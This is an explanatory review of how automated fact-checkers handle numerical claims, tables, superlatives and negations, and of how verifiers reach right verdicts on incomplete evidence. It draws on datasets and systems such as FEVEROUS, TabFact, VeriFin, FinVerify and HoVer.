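| *Tin Harbour* | 1979 | 42 |
| *Low Lamps* | 1984 | 61 |
| *The Salt Ledger* | 1990 | 18 |

Three true claims about the table make different demands on a verifier:

- "*Low Lamps* came out in 1984" repeats one cell.
- "*Low Lamps* sold more copies than *Tin Harbour*" compares two rows.
- "Holt's three novels sold 121,000 copies" requires a sum (42 + 61 + 18 = 121) and the unit in the column heading.

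An entailment model trained on sentences takes only text as input, so a program first turns the table into phrases such as "Year is 1984". The model has learned which wordings tend to go with which verdict, but it has no separate step for adding or subtracting. Matching words is enough to check the claim about 1984 but not the comparison, because the false claim "*Tin Harbour* sold more copies than *Low Lamps*" contains the same words as the true one. The sum is even harder, because 121 appears nowhere in the table. A model that looks for matching figures may reject the true total and accept "Holt's three novels sold 61,000 copies", which repeats a number from the *Low Lamps* row.

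Training can teach a model to make some comparisons, but not reliably. For instance, the Columbia team's repaired verifier couldn't compare two dates even after finding the pages that contained them.

### Giving the verifier the right table

Researchers can test this weakness separately by giving the verifier the table, so that a wrong verdict can't be due to a failed search. According to *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), TabFact does this with 117,854 claims about 16,573 Wikipedia tables, and 54% of the claims are supported while the rest are refuted. The claims are about 50% longer than FEVER's. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, cites TabFact as the dataset that set the standard for claims that require counting, adding or comparing.

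On SCITAB, the dataset of tables from computer science papers, the commercial models that Liu and colleagues tested rejected at least four-fifths of the ordinary false claims. Current models can therefore do fairly well when given one table, although this figure leaves out the true claims they wrongly rejected. In practice, a verifier also has to find the table and combine it with text from elsewhere.

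### How FEVEROUS mixes tables and text

Aly and colleagues built FEVEROUS to test the whole task, with 87,026 claims to check against Wikipedia's sentences and tables. Annotators started from a highlighted passage of four sentences or, twice as often, from a table of 5 to 50 rows, and wrote three claims about it. The first claim used only the highlighted material. If that was a table, they combined several cells where they could, by comparing, filtering, counting or adding. For the second claim, they brought in information from elsewhere on the page or from other pages. For the third, they altered one of the first two, most often by negating it or swapping a name.

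One example in the guidelines starts from the claim that Jeff Gordon had the most points at the 1998 Pepsi 400, a stock car race. In the extended version, Gordon's points at the end of the season exceeded those of all the drivers at another race combined. To check this, a verifier has to find a second table, add up a column and compare the total with Gordon's season points, which come from elsewhere.

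A different annotator then searched Wikipedia for evidence and chose one of the three usual verdicts, in line with Kleene's rule. If a claim depended on a whole column, as a superlative does, the annotator marked every cell in that column. The guidelines allow annotators to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as "refuted", as AVeriTeC's do.

The resulting claims average 25.3 tokens, more than twice as long as FEVER's, and need an average of 1.4 sentences and 3.3 table cells as evidence. About 41% of the evidence sets contain only sentences, 32% only cells and 27% both. The annotators who checked the claims also recorded each claim's main difficulty.

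| Main difficulty | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in several sections or pages (multi-hop) | 14,100 | 16% |
| Combining tables and text | 12,058 | 14% |
| Numerical reasoning | 8,827 | 10% |
| Telling apart things with the same name | 1,754 | 2% |
| Search terms that the claim doesn't contain | 1,148 | 1% |
| Other | 49,139 | 56% |

The table lists only one main difficulty for each claim, so it understates how often difficulties occur together. One claim is that Nimbapur, in India's second-most populous state, has 1,903 residents, nearly half of whom don't work. Aly and colleagues use it as an example of numerical reasoning because the verifier has to calculate the share of non-workers. But the verifier also has to check the state's population rank, and the evidence for that may well be on another page.

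People found these claims hard too. When two annotators checked the same claim, their agreement (kappa) was 0.65, rising to 0.92 when they had chosen identical evidence. When one chose "supported" and the other "refuted", Aly and colleagues found that some annotators had miscounted a large number of cells. Others had overlooked a false detail in a long claim, as language models also do when the other parts are true.

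### What the 18% score measures

FEVEROUS has its own version of the FEVER score, which lets a verifier submit up to five sentences and 25 table cells. Unlike FEVER, it has gold evidence even for claims labelled "not enough information", namely the most relevant material the annotator could find. A verifier that finds nothing and always abstains therefore scores close to zero.

Aly and colleagues' baseline scored 18%. It uses names in the claim and a word search to pick five pages, then keeps the five sentences and three tables closest to the claim. One language model then selects cells from the tables, and another reads the cells and sentences as text and gives a verdict. A version limited to sentences scored 12%, and one limited to tables scored 5%.

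Most of the loss came from the search for evidence. On the test set, the baseline found complete evidence for only 29% of claims. On the development set, the five pages it retrieved included 69% of the pages it needed, and the three tables it retrieved included 56% of the needed tables. Even when it had the right table, it selected only 69% of the needed cells, and a single missing cell can make a count or sum wrong.

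With gold evidence, the verdict model reached an F1 of 0.89 on supported claims and 0.87 on refuted ones. It could have done so without learning to calculate, because numerical reasoning was the main difficulty for only a tenth of the claims. A model that guessed at all of those and judged the rest well would lose only about five points. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline ignores numerical reasoning.

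The verdict model was also less accurate in the full system than its scores on gold evidence would suggest. On the development set, the system found complete evidence for 29% of claims and both found complete evidence and gave the correct verdict for 19%, so its verdict was right about two-thirds of the time when it had the evidence. The extra sentences and table cells probably lowered its accuracy, much as extra evidence had not helped the Columbia verifier on multi-hop claims.

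Claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes were the hardest to recognise. Only 3% of the training claims had the label "not enough information", and the model's F1 on that label was 0.09. The researchers made more examples by deleting a sentence or a table from evidence that contained both, which raised the F1 to 0.34.

### Four places to go wrong

A wrong verdict on a numerical claim can come from several different mistakes. The table of Holt's sales is enough to illustrate them:

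- A verifier can read the wrong cell, for example by taking the 61 from the *Low Lamps* row as the sales of *Tin Harbour*.
- It can choose the wrong operation. Holt's novels sold 40,333 copies on average if "average" is the mean, but 42,000 if it is the median.
- It can choose the right cells and the right operation and then get the sum wrong.
- It can mishandle units, rounding or dates. "*Tin Harbour* sold 42 copies" matches the cell but is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

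*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count of such mistakes. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 to assign one category to each of 190 wrong answers that language-model agents had given to questions about company accounts.

| Kind of error | Share of 190 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 76.3% | An agent used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the US fell 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. |
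| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 16.8% | An agent called 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations "the majority". |
| Figures that aren't comparable | 4.2% | An agent divided a Caterpillar segment's revenue by the company's total revenue instead of the total for reportable segments. |
| Wrong period | 1.6% | An agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. |
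| Arithmetic or sign | 1.1% | An agent calculated −27 + 21 = −6 and reported an increase of $6 million. |

On this evidence, repeating the arithmetic would catch about one error in a hundred. But no person checked the categories, and only the earliest error in each answer was counted, so miscalculations that followed a wrong figure are missing. The agents could also use tools and were answering questions rather than judging claims. An entailment model that does no arithmetic would presumably have a different mix of errors.

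Verifiers that look for matching figures have particular trouble with claims that take a real number from the wrong place. According to Guan and colleagues' summary of *NumTrace* (2026), another study of financial agents, most of the faulty claims passed a check on the number itself but failed a check on which company, item, period, unit or scope it belonged to.

### Turning the claim into a calculation

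One remedy is to have a language model translate the claim into a short program. For the claim about Holt's total sales, the model would write a program that adds up the "copies sold" column and multiplies the total by 1,000. The program returns 121,000, and the verifier compares this with the figure in the claim. The model still has to choose the cells, the operation and the unit, but the program does the arithmetic.

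The prompts in *NumTrace* keep these choices separate. In the calculation step, the model receives facts already extracted from the documents. It returns a formula, the facts it uses and a scale for each fact, such as 1,000 for a figure printed in thousands. If the answer is wrong, a reader can see whether the fact, the scale or the formula caused the error.

Claims about relations between things can become database queries. ClaimPKG marks unnamed people with placeholders and lets its model write only names that exist in the database, so a query can't fail because of a misspelt or invented name. Pham and colleagues report that the whole system was 9 to 12 percentage points more accurate on FactKG than earlier systems. Kekatos and colleagues describe a more recent dataset that pairs 43,821 claims with logical formulas, including formulas that count and compare. The dataset comes with a program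 that evaluates the formulas.

A third option is to write the claim as constraints for a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true. If a claim put Holt's total sales at 131,000, the conditions would be the three sales figures, the rule that the total is their sum, and the claimed total. These can't all be true, so the solver reports a contradiction and lists the conflicting conditions.

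### How VeriFin checks a company's accounts

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses a solver to check answers about the annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A machine-readable version of each report, in a format called XBRL, labels each figure with its item, period and unit. Companies also file a record of which items are added or subtracted to get each subtotal.

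In one example, the question is what Apple's total operating expenses were in fiscal 2025. The language model identifies the measure, period, unit and items required. VeriFin then looks up the filed values, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. It takes the formula from the question, the company's own record of subtotals, a list of standard definitions or an explicit definition in the filing. If none of these gives a clear formula, or if it can't find one of the values, it abstains. The solver receives three conditions:

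(each xᵢ = its filed value) and (v̂ = f(x)) and (|v̂ − v| ≤ τ)

Here f is the formula, v̂ is the calculated total, v is the answer to be checked, and τ is the allowance for rounding, which is half of the last unit reported. The calculated total is $62,151 million, so any answer more than half a million dollars away from it fails. In the table given to the answering model, the missing figure is next to the previous year's total, $57,467 million. An answer that copied the previous year's total would be off by $4,684 million and fail.

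VeriFin chooses the values and the formula without using the answer it is checking. This distinguishes it from a system that has a language model write a program from scratch, because that model may repeat any mistake that produced the answer.

### None accepted, out of 92

Kekatos and colleagues report that VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. This overstates the result in the original paper, in which Hall and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 600 questions about the accounts of 28 companies. Only 92 of those answers were incorrect.

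| Method | Incorrect answers accepted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| No check | 92 |
| Language model given the right formula and figures | 75 |
| Language model that writes a Python program | 6 |
| VeriFin | 0 |

The second row is the most surprising. The model had the correct formula and the figures for it, so it only had to calculate the result and compare it with the answer. It still accepted 82% of the incorrect answers, so supplying the right calculation evidently doesn't make a model carry it out.

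The comparison with Python programs is less clear, because the two methods allowed for rounding differently. The programs' results counted as a match if the answer was within 1%, which for Apple's expenses is more than $600 million, while VeriFin allowed $500,000. Some of the six incorrect answers may have passed only because of the looser rule.

The questions also suit VeriFin because Hall and colleagues generated them from the same company records of subtotals that VeriFin uses to find the formula. They therefore ran a second test on 67 questions from FinanceBench, an existing dataset. VeriFin again accepted no incorrect answers, but it accepted only 28 of the 46 correct ones, rejecting 9 and abstaining on the other 9.

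On the main test, VeriFin rejected 46 correct answers, or 9%. These false rejections matter more as the answering model improves. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 3 of the 600 answers were incorrect. VeriFin rejected all 3 along with 37 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of the answers it rejected were correct.

The list of conflicting conditions still helps. When Hall and colleagues told Haiku only that its answer was wrong, it corrected 9 of 39 answers. When they also showed it which values and formula the answer conflicted with, it corrected 17 of 42 on the first attempt.

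### Where nobody has filed the formula

Guan and colleagues ran their own checker, FinVerify, on the same two sets of answers. It also compares answers with filed values, and adds checks on dates, units and definitions. For example, it rejects an answer in millions if the question asks for billions. On the 600 questions, it accepted one incorrect answer and rejected 17 correct ones. But Guan and colleagues count 96 of the answers as incorrect, not 92, so the two teams label at least four answers differently. A result of zero could depend on such disagreements.

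Labels were also a problem on FinanceBench, where FinVerify accepted four answers labelled incorrect. One gave 20.0 where the reference answer has "approximately $20 billion". Another gave −3.0 where the reference describes a fall from 24.6% to 21.6%. Many readers would mark both right, apart from the missing units.

FinVerify improved results much less when it had only a passage and a table to work from. In the FinQA dataset, 83.9% of all answers were correct, compared with 89.0% of those FinVerify accepted. In TAT-QA, a similar dataset, the figure rose only from 90.9% to 92.1%. Most numerical claims in newspapers and political speeches don't come with filed, labelled figures and an official formula, so these smaller gains are probably a better guide to what such a checker could do with them.

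Answers that agents had reached in several steps were even harder to verify. FinVerify was tested on 357 of them, including the 190 wrong answers on which its error categories were based. It accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while a language model acting as a judge accepted 120. But it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, compared with 155 for the judge. Because FinVerify could read filing tables that the judge couldn't, the comparison doesn't show how much its rules contributed.

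### A correct answer to the wrong question

A solver guarantees only that its conclusion follows from the formula it received. If the formula misrepresents the claim, the verifier returns what Kekatos and colleagues call a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate, because the proof survives scrutiny that a verdict alone would not.

They give the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." Before calculating anything, the verifier has to decide what fell, over which months, by which measure and according to which version of the official figures. Suppose the unemployment rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%. The claim is true if "10%" means a tenth of the earlier rate, but false if it means ten percentage points. The number of unemployed people could also have fallen by a different percentage, since the size of the workforce changes. A solver would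 correctly verify or reject whichever version the translating model wrote, even if the speaker meant another.

Real numerical claims often have this problem. Citing QuanTemp, a dataset of real-world numerical claims, Kekatos and colleagues conclude that working out which measure the speaker intended is harder than the arithmetic. They found research on how often such translations fail in legal reasoning, but no equivalent study for fact-checking among the 121 works they reviewed.

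Some safeguards reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. VeriFin abstains if it can't find a clear formula from an accepted source. FinVerify has its language model quote the evidence for each figure, and a program discards any quote that isn't in the source or doesn't contain the number. But a genuine quote can still carry the wrong period or unit, and Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened. They also warn that an answer can pass if its calculation is consistent but starts from the wrong financial item.

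The translation of a compound claim may also cover only some of its parts. In the claim about Nimbapur, the population and the share of non-workers translate easily into a formula. The state's rank among Indian states needs other evidence, and a model that concentrates on the numbers may leave it out. An attacker could exploit this with "Holt's three novels, all written in Lisbon, sold 121,000 copies." The solver would confirm the total, and a verifier that applied this result to the whole sentence would accept the part about Lisbon unchecked.

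## Can a verifier establish "the only", "the first" or "never"?

The total for Holt's three novels depends on figures that a verifier can look up by name, but other claims depend on things they don't name. Hidey and colleagues take an example from the fact-checking literature, "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa." The sentence names one country, but it is true only if every other country in Africa is larger.

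### The hidden "every"

Africa has 54 members of the United Nations. If "smallest" refers to area, the claim has this form:

Lesotho is a country in Africa, and for every other country x in Africa, area(x) > area(Lesotho)

This claim is a conjunction of 54 parts, but its wording states only one. One false part is enough to refute it, while supporting it requires evidence for all 54. Having a program split the claim doesn't help much, because the program has to get the names of the other 53 countries from somewhere else.

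Other words hide an "every" too, as some invented claims about Holt show.

| Claim | What it implies about other cases | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Holt is the only Norwegian to have won the prize. | No other Norwegian has won it. | another Norwegian winner |
| Holt was the first Norwegian to win the prize. | No Norwegian won it before her. | an earlier Norwegian winner |
| Holt never visited Lisbon. | She was not there on any day of her life. | a record of one visit |

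The claims about the prize also include the ordinary assertion that Holt is Norwegian and won it. Her encyclopedia page may confirm this, and a verifier that checks only the most prominent part of a claim will then accept the whole claim. An attacker can therefore make a true sentence false by adding "only", without changing a name, date or number.

Negating a claim reverses whether it is easier to support or refute. One smaller country is enough to support "Lesotho is not the smallest country in Africa." Thorne and colleagues mention an older dataset with claims such as "not all birds can fly", which a single flightless species supports. In their guidelines for FEVER, one sentence about seven Academy Awards refutes the claim that *Schindler's List* received no awards. An annotator could support the same claim about a film that had won nothing only with a source that said so or a complete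 list of awards.

### Three routes to a verdict on Lesotho

The Lesotho claim is false. The country covers about 30,000 km², and eleven African countries are smaller, from Seychelles (about 460 km²) to Equatorial Guinea (about 28,000 km²). A verifier could discover this in three ways.

A verifier could look for a source that states the conclusion. FEVER's claim about the Rodney King riots can be checked this way, because the page on Los Angeles County calls it the most populous county in the country. The verifier then relies on the page's comparison instead of comparing counties itself. A page that calls Seychelles the smallest country in Africa is enough to refute the claim about Lesotho, provided that the claim and the page use the same measure of size and the same definition of Africa. Writers often call the Gambia the smallest country in mainland Africa, so a verifier that overlooks "mainland"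 will find two countries described as the smallest in Africa.

Lucas Graves, a fact-checking researcher quoted by the journalism institute Poynter (2018), describes an automated version of this route. A program can test the Lesotho claim "without logically interpreting it" by searching a large collection of text, or the whole web, for similar language. The program then repeats any mistakes in that text, and writers often get this kind of sentence slightly wrong. A footnote in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of gaps in databases of facts, describes Marie Curie as one of two people to receive two Nobel Prizes. Five people had done so by then, including John Bardeen, who won the physics prize twice. The footnote's count is correct only for people who won in two different fields.

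The second route uses a list of African countries with their areas. Any country listed with a smaller area than Lesotho's refutes the claim, even if the list has gaps. But a gap can make a false claim look true. If the list left out Seychelles, a verifier would accept "São Tomé and Príncipe is the smallest country in Africa," because Seychelles is the only smaller one. This route assumes that the list has every country and a comparable figure for each.

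Even a verifier that reads the list correctly may get no credit for it, depending on the scoring rules. Under the rules that Aly and colleagues set for FEVEROUS, the gold evidence for such a claim would be the whole column of 54 areas, which exceeds the limit of 25 cells. The verifier could earn the point only if the annotators had also recorded a shorter set of evidence, such as a sentence that states the result.

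The third route is to search for a smaller country and accept the claim if none turns up. This assumes the search would have found one if it existed. For "never", this is often the only route, since few sources list what a person did not do.

### When a missing entry means "no"

Computer scientists met this problem in databases. In 1978, Raymond Reiter described the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats a fact as false if the database doesn't imply it. People read railway timetables this way. If a timetable shows no train at noon, they assume there isn't one. In the same year, Keith Clark described negation as failure, a related procedure in which a program concludes "not P" once every attempt to prove P has failed. He justified it by reading the program's rules as complete definitions that list every way P can be true. Under the open-world assumption, by contrast, a fact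 missing from the database may be true or false.

Razniewski and colleagues express the difference using a record K and an ideal record Kⁱ, which contains every true statement on the subject:

- closed world: if a statement is not in K, it is not in Kⁱ
- open world: a statement that is not in K may or may not be in Kⁱ

Their example is a short entry on Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Physics. Under the closed-world assumption, a verifier correctly concludes that she was not Australian. But it also wrongly concludes that she was not French, and it would accept "Marie Curie won only one Nobel Prize", because the entry omits her French citizenship and her prize in chemistry. Under the open-world assumption, it makes neither mistake, but it can't answer "no" to any question from a record that contains only positive statements.

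Liu and colleagues used "closed-world assumption" more loosely, for a standard that rejects any claim with an unsupported part. Rejecting a claim for lack of support is weaker than concluding that it is false, and only concluding that it is false allows a verifier to support an "only" or a "never".

A practical compromise is to treat some parts of a record as complete and others as possibly incomplete. One common rule assumes that if a record gives any value for a property, it gives all of them. This works for birthplaces but fails for Curie's citizenships. A more careful method marks particular lists as complete, as the film database IMDb does for some casts. A known total can also show whether a list is complete. If Curie received 37 awards, as Razniewski and colleagues suppose, an entry with two of them is about 5% complete, which is too incomplete to show what she didn't win.

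The total has to match the definition in the claim. A list of 54 African countries is complete if "country" means a member of the United Nations, but the African Union has 55 members because it includes the Sahrawi Republic. Some groups have no definite total. Razniewski and colleagues point out that nobody can say how many hobbies Albert Einstein had, or how many islands a country has until someone decides whether rocks count. To avoid this problem, the FEVEROUS guidelines require writers to narrow their claims. Writers can't claim that "Michael Ballack scored the most goals", but they can make the same claim about one season of the German league.

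FEVER's annotators mostly followed the open-world assumption. Under their guidelines, a list of someone's films or jobs is "not necessarily exclusive", so a page that calls a man an actor doesn't refute the claim that he was a lawyer. But the guidelines also give "India borders 6 countries" as a true claim, based on a sentence that names six neighbours. If the claim means exactly six, the sentence supports it only if the list is complete, and India's government counts a seventh neighbour, Afghanistan, because it claims territory that Pakistan controls. Elsewhere the guidelines treat numbers as minimums, since someone who won five Academy Awards also won three. Adding "only" to a claim would rule out that reading, but the guidelines don't appear to have a rule for the word.

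If nobody has marked a list as complete, statistics can help estimate how many entries are missing. One method treats each edit to a shared database as a random draw from the real world. Suppose a database has 40 winners of a prize, and in one month volunteers edit the entries of 30 of them, 6 of them only once. The estimated total is 40 ÷ (1 − 6/30) = 50, so about ten winners are missing. In tests on Wikidata, a public database of facts, such estimates converged on the true total for five of eight groups. But they don't identify the missing winners, so a verifier still can't confirm that someone is "the only Norwegian" to win, because one of the ten might also be Norwegian.

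### Why a search can't report that nothing exists

A search engine set to return the five pages most similar to a query returns five even if none is useful. If the query repeats the words of the Lesotho claim, pages about Lesotho and Africa's geography rank high. The page on the Comoros would refute the claim, but it ranks low because it gives the area of the Comoros and need not mention Lesotho.

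The verifier then receives the same five pages whether no smaller country exists or eleven exist but their pages ranked sixth or lower. The entailment model therefore has to give the same verdict in both cases.

Thorne and colleagues trained early verifiers by pairing claims labelled "not enough information" with a random Wikipedia sentence or one from the closest page. A model trained this way learns to abstain when its search results are irrelevant. Abstaining is safe, but the model will support a "never" claim only if some page states it.

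Kekatos and colleagues observe that researchers who check claims against a network of linked facts routinely treat a missing connection as a sign that a claim is false, even when the network is incomplete. They warn that when they write "we identified no" study in their own review, this is "not a proof of non-existence".

For a small, well-known group, a language model could look up every member instead of searching for evidence that no counterexample exists. It could list the other 53 countries and look up each one's area. To refute the Lesotho claim, it would need to find the area of only one of the eleven smaller countries. Supporting a true superlative is harder because it requires all 53 figures. Even with a 98% chance of finding each one, the model would find them all only 34% of the time. Each comparison can also be difficult if the claim's wording doesn't suggest good search terms,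 a problem that Kim and Allan designed some of their claims to test. For "Holt never visited Lisbon", there is no list to work through.

### Refuting an invention means proving a "never"

The same difficulty arises with claims that contain no "only" or "never". One rumour held that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. To contradict it directly, a verifier needs evidence that this will not happen, and nobody writes that before the rumour exists. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) examined how professional fact-checkers handle such cases, using 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that text-based verifiers couldn't be expected to check, such as those about manipulated images. The table shows how the fact-checkers refuted the other 75.

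| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the reasoning or source behind it didn't support it | 35 | 47% |
| Finding evidence that made it impossible | 20 | 27% |
| Tracing it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 19% |
| Pointing out that no trusted evidence supported it | 5 | 7% |
| Relying on expert statements | 1 | 1% |

Most verifiers look for evidence that makes a claim impossible, and such evidence was available for about a quarter of these claims. One was that the politician Ron DeSantis was never asked about the coronavirus, which a single interview transcript refutes. Another was that illegal immigration "wasn't a subject that was on anybody's mind" until Donald Trump raised it. One earlier remark by anyone refutes the literal claim. To test a fairer reading, the fact-checker has to count how often people discussed the subject before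 and after he raised it.

Fact-checkers showed that the shark rumour rested on a false assumption, that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. This removes the reason to believe the rumour without proving that no sharks will die. Glockner and colleagues argue that a verifier can't copy this method by comparing texts. A statement about squalene doesn't contradict the claim and becomes relevant only once the verifier knows that the claim came from a mistake about squalene. A verifier that could trace a post to its source might get around this. The sample is small and comes from two American sites, and some claims could have gone in more than one row, but the gap between a quarter and the rest is too wide for that to matter much.

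Once fact-checkers publish an article about a claim, later searches find it, which makes tests on old claims misleadingly easy. In MultiFC, a dataset of claims from fact-checking sites with search results as evidence, Glockner and colleagues identified 16,244 false claims. For at least 70% of them, the search results appeared to include a fact-check or text that repeated one. A model trained on this data labelled 59% of PolitiFact claims correctly when such results were present and 26% when they weren't.

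The team also read the search results for 100 false claims where their automatic method had found no fact-check among the results. Only 15 of these claims had refuting evidence from a source other than a fact-check. For 40 claims, the results included text that supported the falsehood. In 35 of those cases the text was itself misinformation, which a search for text similar to a rumour tends to find.

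### How much should a failed search count?

Whether a failed search means anything depends on the chance that it would have succeeded. Call this chance d, for detection, and let p be the probability that a claim such as "Holt is the only Norwegian to have won the prize" is true before anyone searches. If the claim is true, the search finds no counterexample. If it is false, the search still finds none with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is true after a failed search is:

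p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The table gives the result for two starting points. The lower one is roughly the share of true claims among those PolitiFact checked in 2021, which Glockner and colleagues put at under 10%.

| Chance of finding an existing counterexample (d) | If the claim was 50% likely | If the claim was 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 15% | 54% | 12% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
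| 72% | 78% | 28% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

Two of these rows have some basis in data. The 15% row matches the 15 in 100 false claims for which Glockner and colleagues found independent refuting evidence. When a search succeeds that rarely, its failure should hardly change anyone's mind about a claim. The 72% comes from FEVER, whose ordinary annotators found 72% of the evidence sentences that experts with no suggested time limit found. Their chance of finding at least one sentence per claim was probably higher than 72%, because they missed the most when there were dozens to find, such as the 34 sentences that experts marked as evidence that Akshay Kumar is an actor.

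The number of counterexamples matters for the same reason. Suppose a search has an independent 20% chance of finding each smaller country. It has a 91% chance of finding at least one of the eleven that refute the Lesotho claim, but only a 20% chance of finding Seychelles, the one country that refutes the claim about São Tomé and Príncipe. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence for a claim when the claim would have few exceptions if false. An attacker has the best chance of getting a false "only" or "first" accepted by choosing one with a single, obscure exception.

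Repeating a search adds little if it returns the same pages. A new query adds more, especially if it names a possible counterexample. Even so, raising a claim's probability from 50% to 95% would require a d (the chance of finding a counterexample if one exists) of about 95%. Starting from 10%, it would require a d of more than 99%.

The same logic applies in reverse to the five claims that fact-checkers rejected for lack of support, since a true event should leave a trace. The killing of half a million sharks would probably make the news, so a lack of reports is strong evidence against it, but it would be weak evidence against a private conversation. The FEVEROUS guidelines allow annotators to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "refuted" through a similar judgement, based on whether the claim would mislead them given the evidence they found. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends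 partly on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia page to mention.

### What a direct test would need

It is hard to tell from the main datasets how often verifiers get these claims wrong. Hidey and colleagues cite the Lesotho example, but superlatives are not one of the claim types in their attack. Their temporal claims use phrases such as "the first governor of the Indiana Territory", but only to identify a person, so the verifier never has to establish that he was first. The claim writers for FEVEROUS were asked for superlatives and "first" claims, but the dataset has no separate category for them, so its scores mix them with other claims. Without separate scores, it is also unclear whether newer language models handle these claims better.

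Researchers could test this directly with pairs of claims such as "Seychelles is the smallest country in Africa" and "São Tomé and Príncipe is the smallest country in Africa." They would remove every sentence that states the answer but keep the pages that give each country's area. They would then record the verdict on both claims and whether the search for the false claim returned the area of Seychelles. If the verifier accepted the false claim when the search had not returned that area, it treated a failed search as proof. If the search had returned it, the verifier failed to compare the two areas. Over many pairs, the share of false claims for which the search found the exception would also estimate d.

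## Can a right verdict rest on incomplete evidence?

A verifier can give the right verdict without finding all the evidence for it, and HoVer's results suggest that this happens often. The HoVer score is the share of claims for which a verifier gives the right verdict and finds at least one supporting sentence from every needed document. Jiang and colleagues' full system gave the right verdict on 73.7% of the claims in the development set, but its HoVer score was only 14.5%. About four in five of its right verdicts therefore lacked evidence from at least one needed document. People got 88% of verdicts right and had a HoVer score of 81%, so fewer than one in ten of their right verdicts lacked such evidence.

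The system was right on at least 69% of the claims with missing evidence. Random guessing would get 50%, so luck doesn't explain the result. The 69% is a minimum because the system lacked evidence from at least one document for at most 85.5% of all claims, and it gave the right verdict without complete evidence on 59.2% of all claims (73.7 − 14.5; 59.2 / 85.5 ≈ 69%).

### Clues in the claim itself

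BERT reached 63.7% accuracy from the claim alone, 13.7 points better than guessing. The full system did 23.7 points better than guessing, so more than half of its advantage could have come from the claim alone.

Some of HoVer's false claims are easy to spot. In one, a program replaced a film title with another name, so that a director's credits include *Showtime*, *Failure to Launch* and Steve Jaggi. Even a reader who knows nothing about the director can see that Steve Jaggi is a person. Jiang and colleagues tried to limit such clues. For example, they chose negated claims so that 60% had no explicit negation word, because models learn to associate "not" with false claims.

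Facts learned in pretraining may also have raised the claim-only score, because Google trained BERT partly on English Wikipedia, the source of HoVer's evidence. The score doesn't separate the effect of those facts from the effect of the claim's wording.

Training on incomplete evidence seems to encourage this kind of guessing. Jiang and colleagues trained one verdict model on gold evidence and another on the sentences their search returned, then tested both on retrieved sentences.

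| Verdict model trained on | Accuracy | HoVer score | Right verdict, evidence incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence | 67.6% | 14.9% | 52.7% |
| Retrieved evidence | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% |

Training on retrieved evidence raised accuracy by six points, but all of the gain came from claims with missing evidence. The training data often paired a supported claim with incomplete evidence and still labeled it "supported". A developer who compared only accuracy would choose this model. By contrast, the repaired Columbia verifier found more evidence for multi-hop claims but judged fewer of them correctly.

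### Questions that need fewer hops than intended

Researchers had already found shortcuts in HotpotQA, the source of HoVer's two-hop claims. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from the reserve's page that the animal is the bonobo, then find the name "pygmy chimpanzee" on the bonobo's page. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal, so the reader can answer without using the reserve's page.

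In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not connect two of them. It scored 67.1 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, close to the best published system's 69.8. People scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and still scored 82.1 when the researchers withheld one of the two meant to be necessary. Of 100 questions that were supposed to link two pages, only 27 required more than one hop. The model's score fell to about 38 when it had to search all of Wikipedia.

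A model can answer some questions without reading a passage if it can choose from a list of answers. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw only the question and the options was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for a similarly trained model that also read the passages. They picked the wrong options at random, which made many easy to rule out. A verifier has only two or three verdicts to choose from, so it might also guess correctly without the evidence.

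Skipping a detail does more harm when checking a claim than when answering a question. A HotpotQA question about who founded Kaiser Ventures describes the founder as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had one founder, so a reader can ignore the description and still answer correctly. In a claim, the same description could be false. A verifier that checked only the founder's name would accept a claim that correctly named him but called him the father of modern aviation.

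### Answers from memory

Large language models store far more factual knowledge than BERT does. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested models on nine datasets without giving them any evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 on a scale where the least informative methods scored about 50. It scored 99.5 on rule-generated claims about cities, but 76.7 on AVeriTeC's real-world claims and 62.8 on a multilingual dataset.

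Searching seems to be worth the effort mainly when a model can't answer from memory. In the same tests, Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, scored 96 on the city claims from memory and 95 with retrieved evidence. On AVeriTeC, retrieval raised its score from 53 to 72. A verifier with poor search can therefore score well on a test built from well-known facts.

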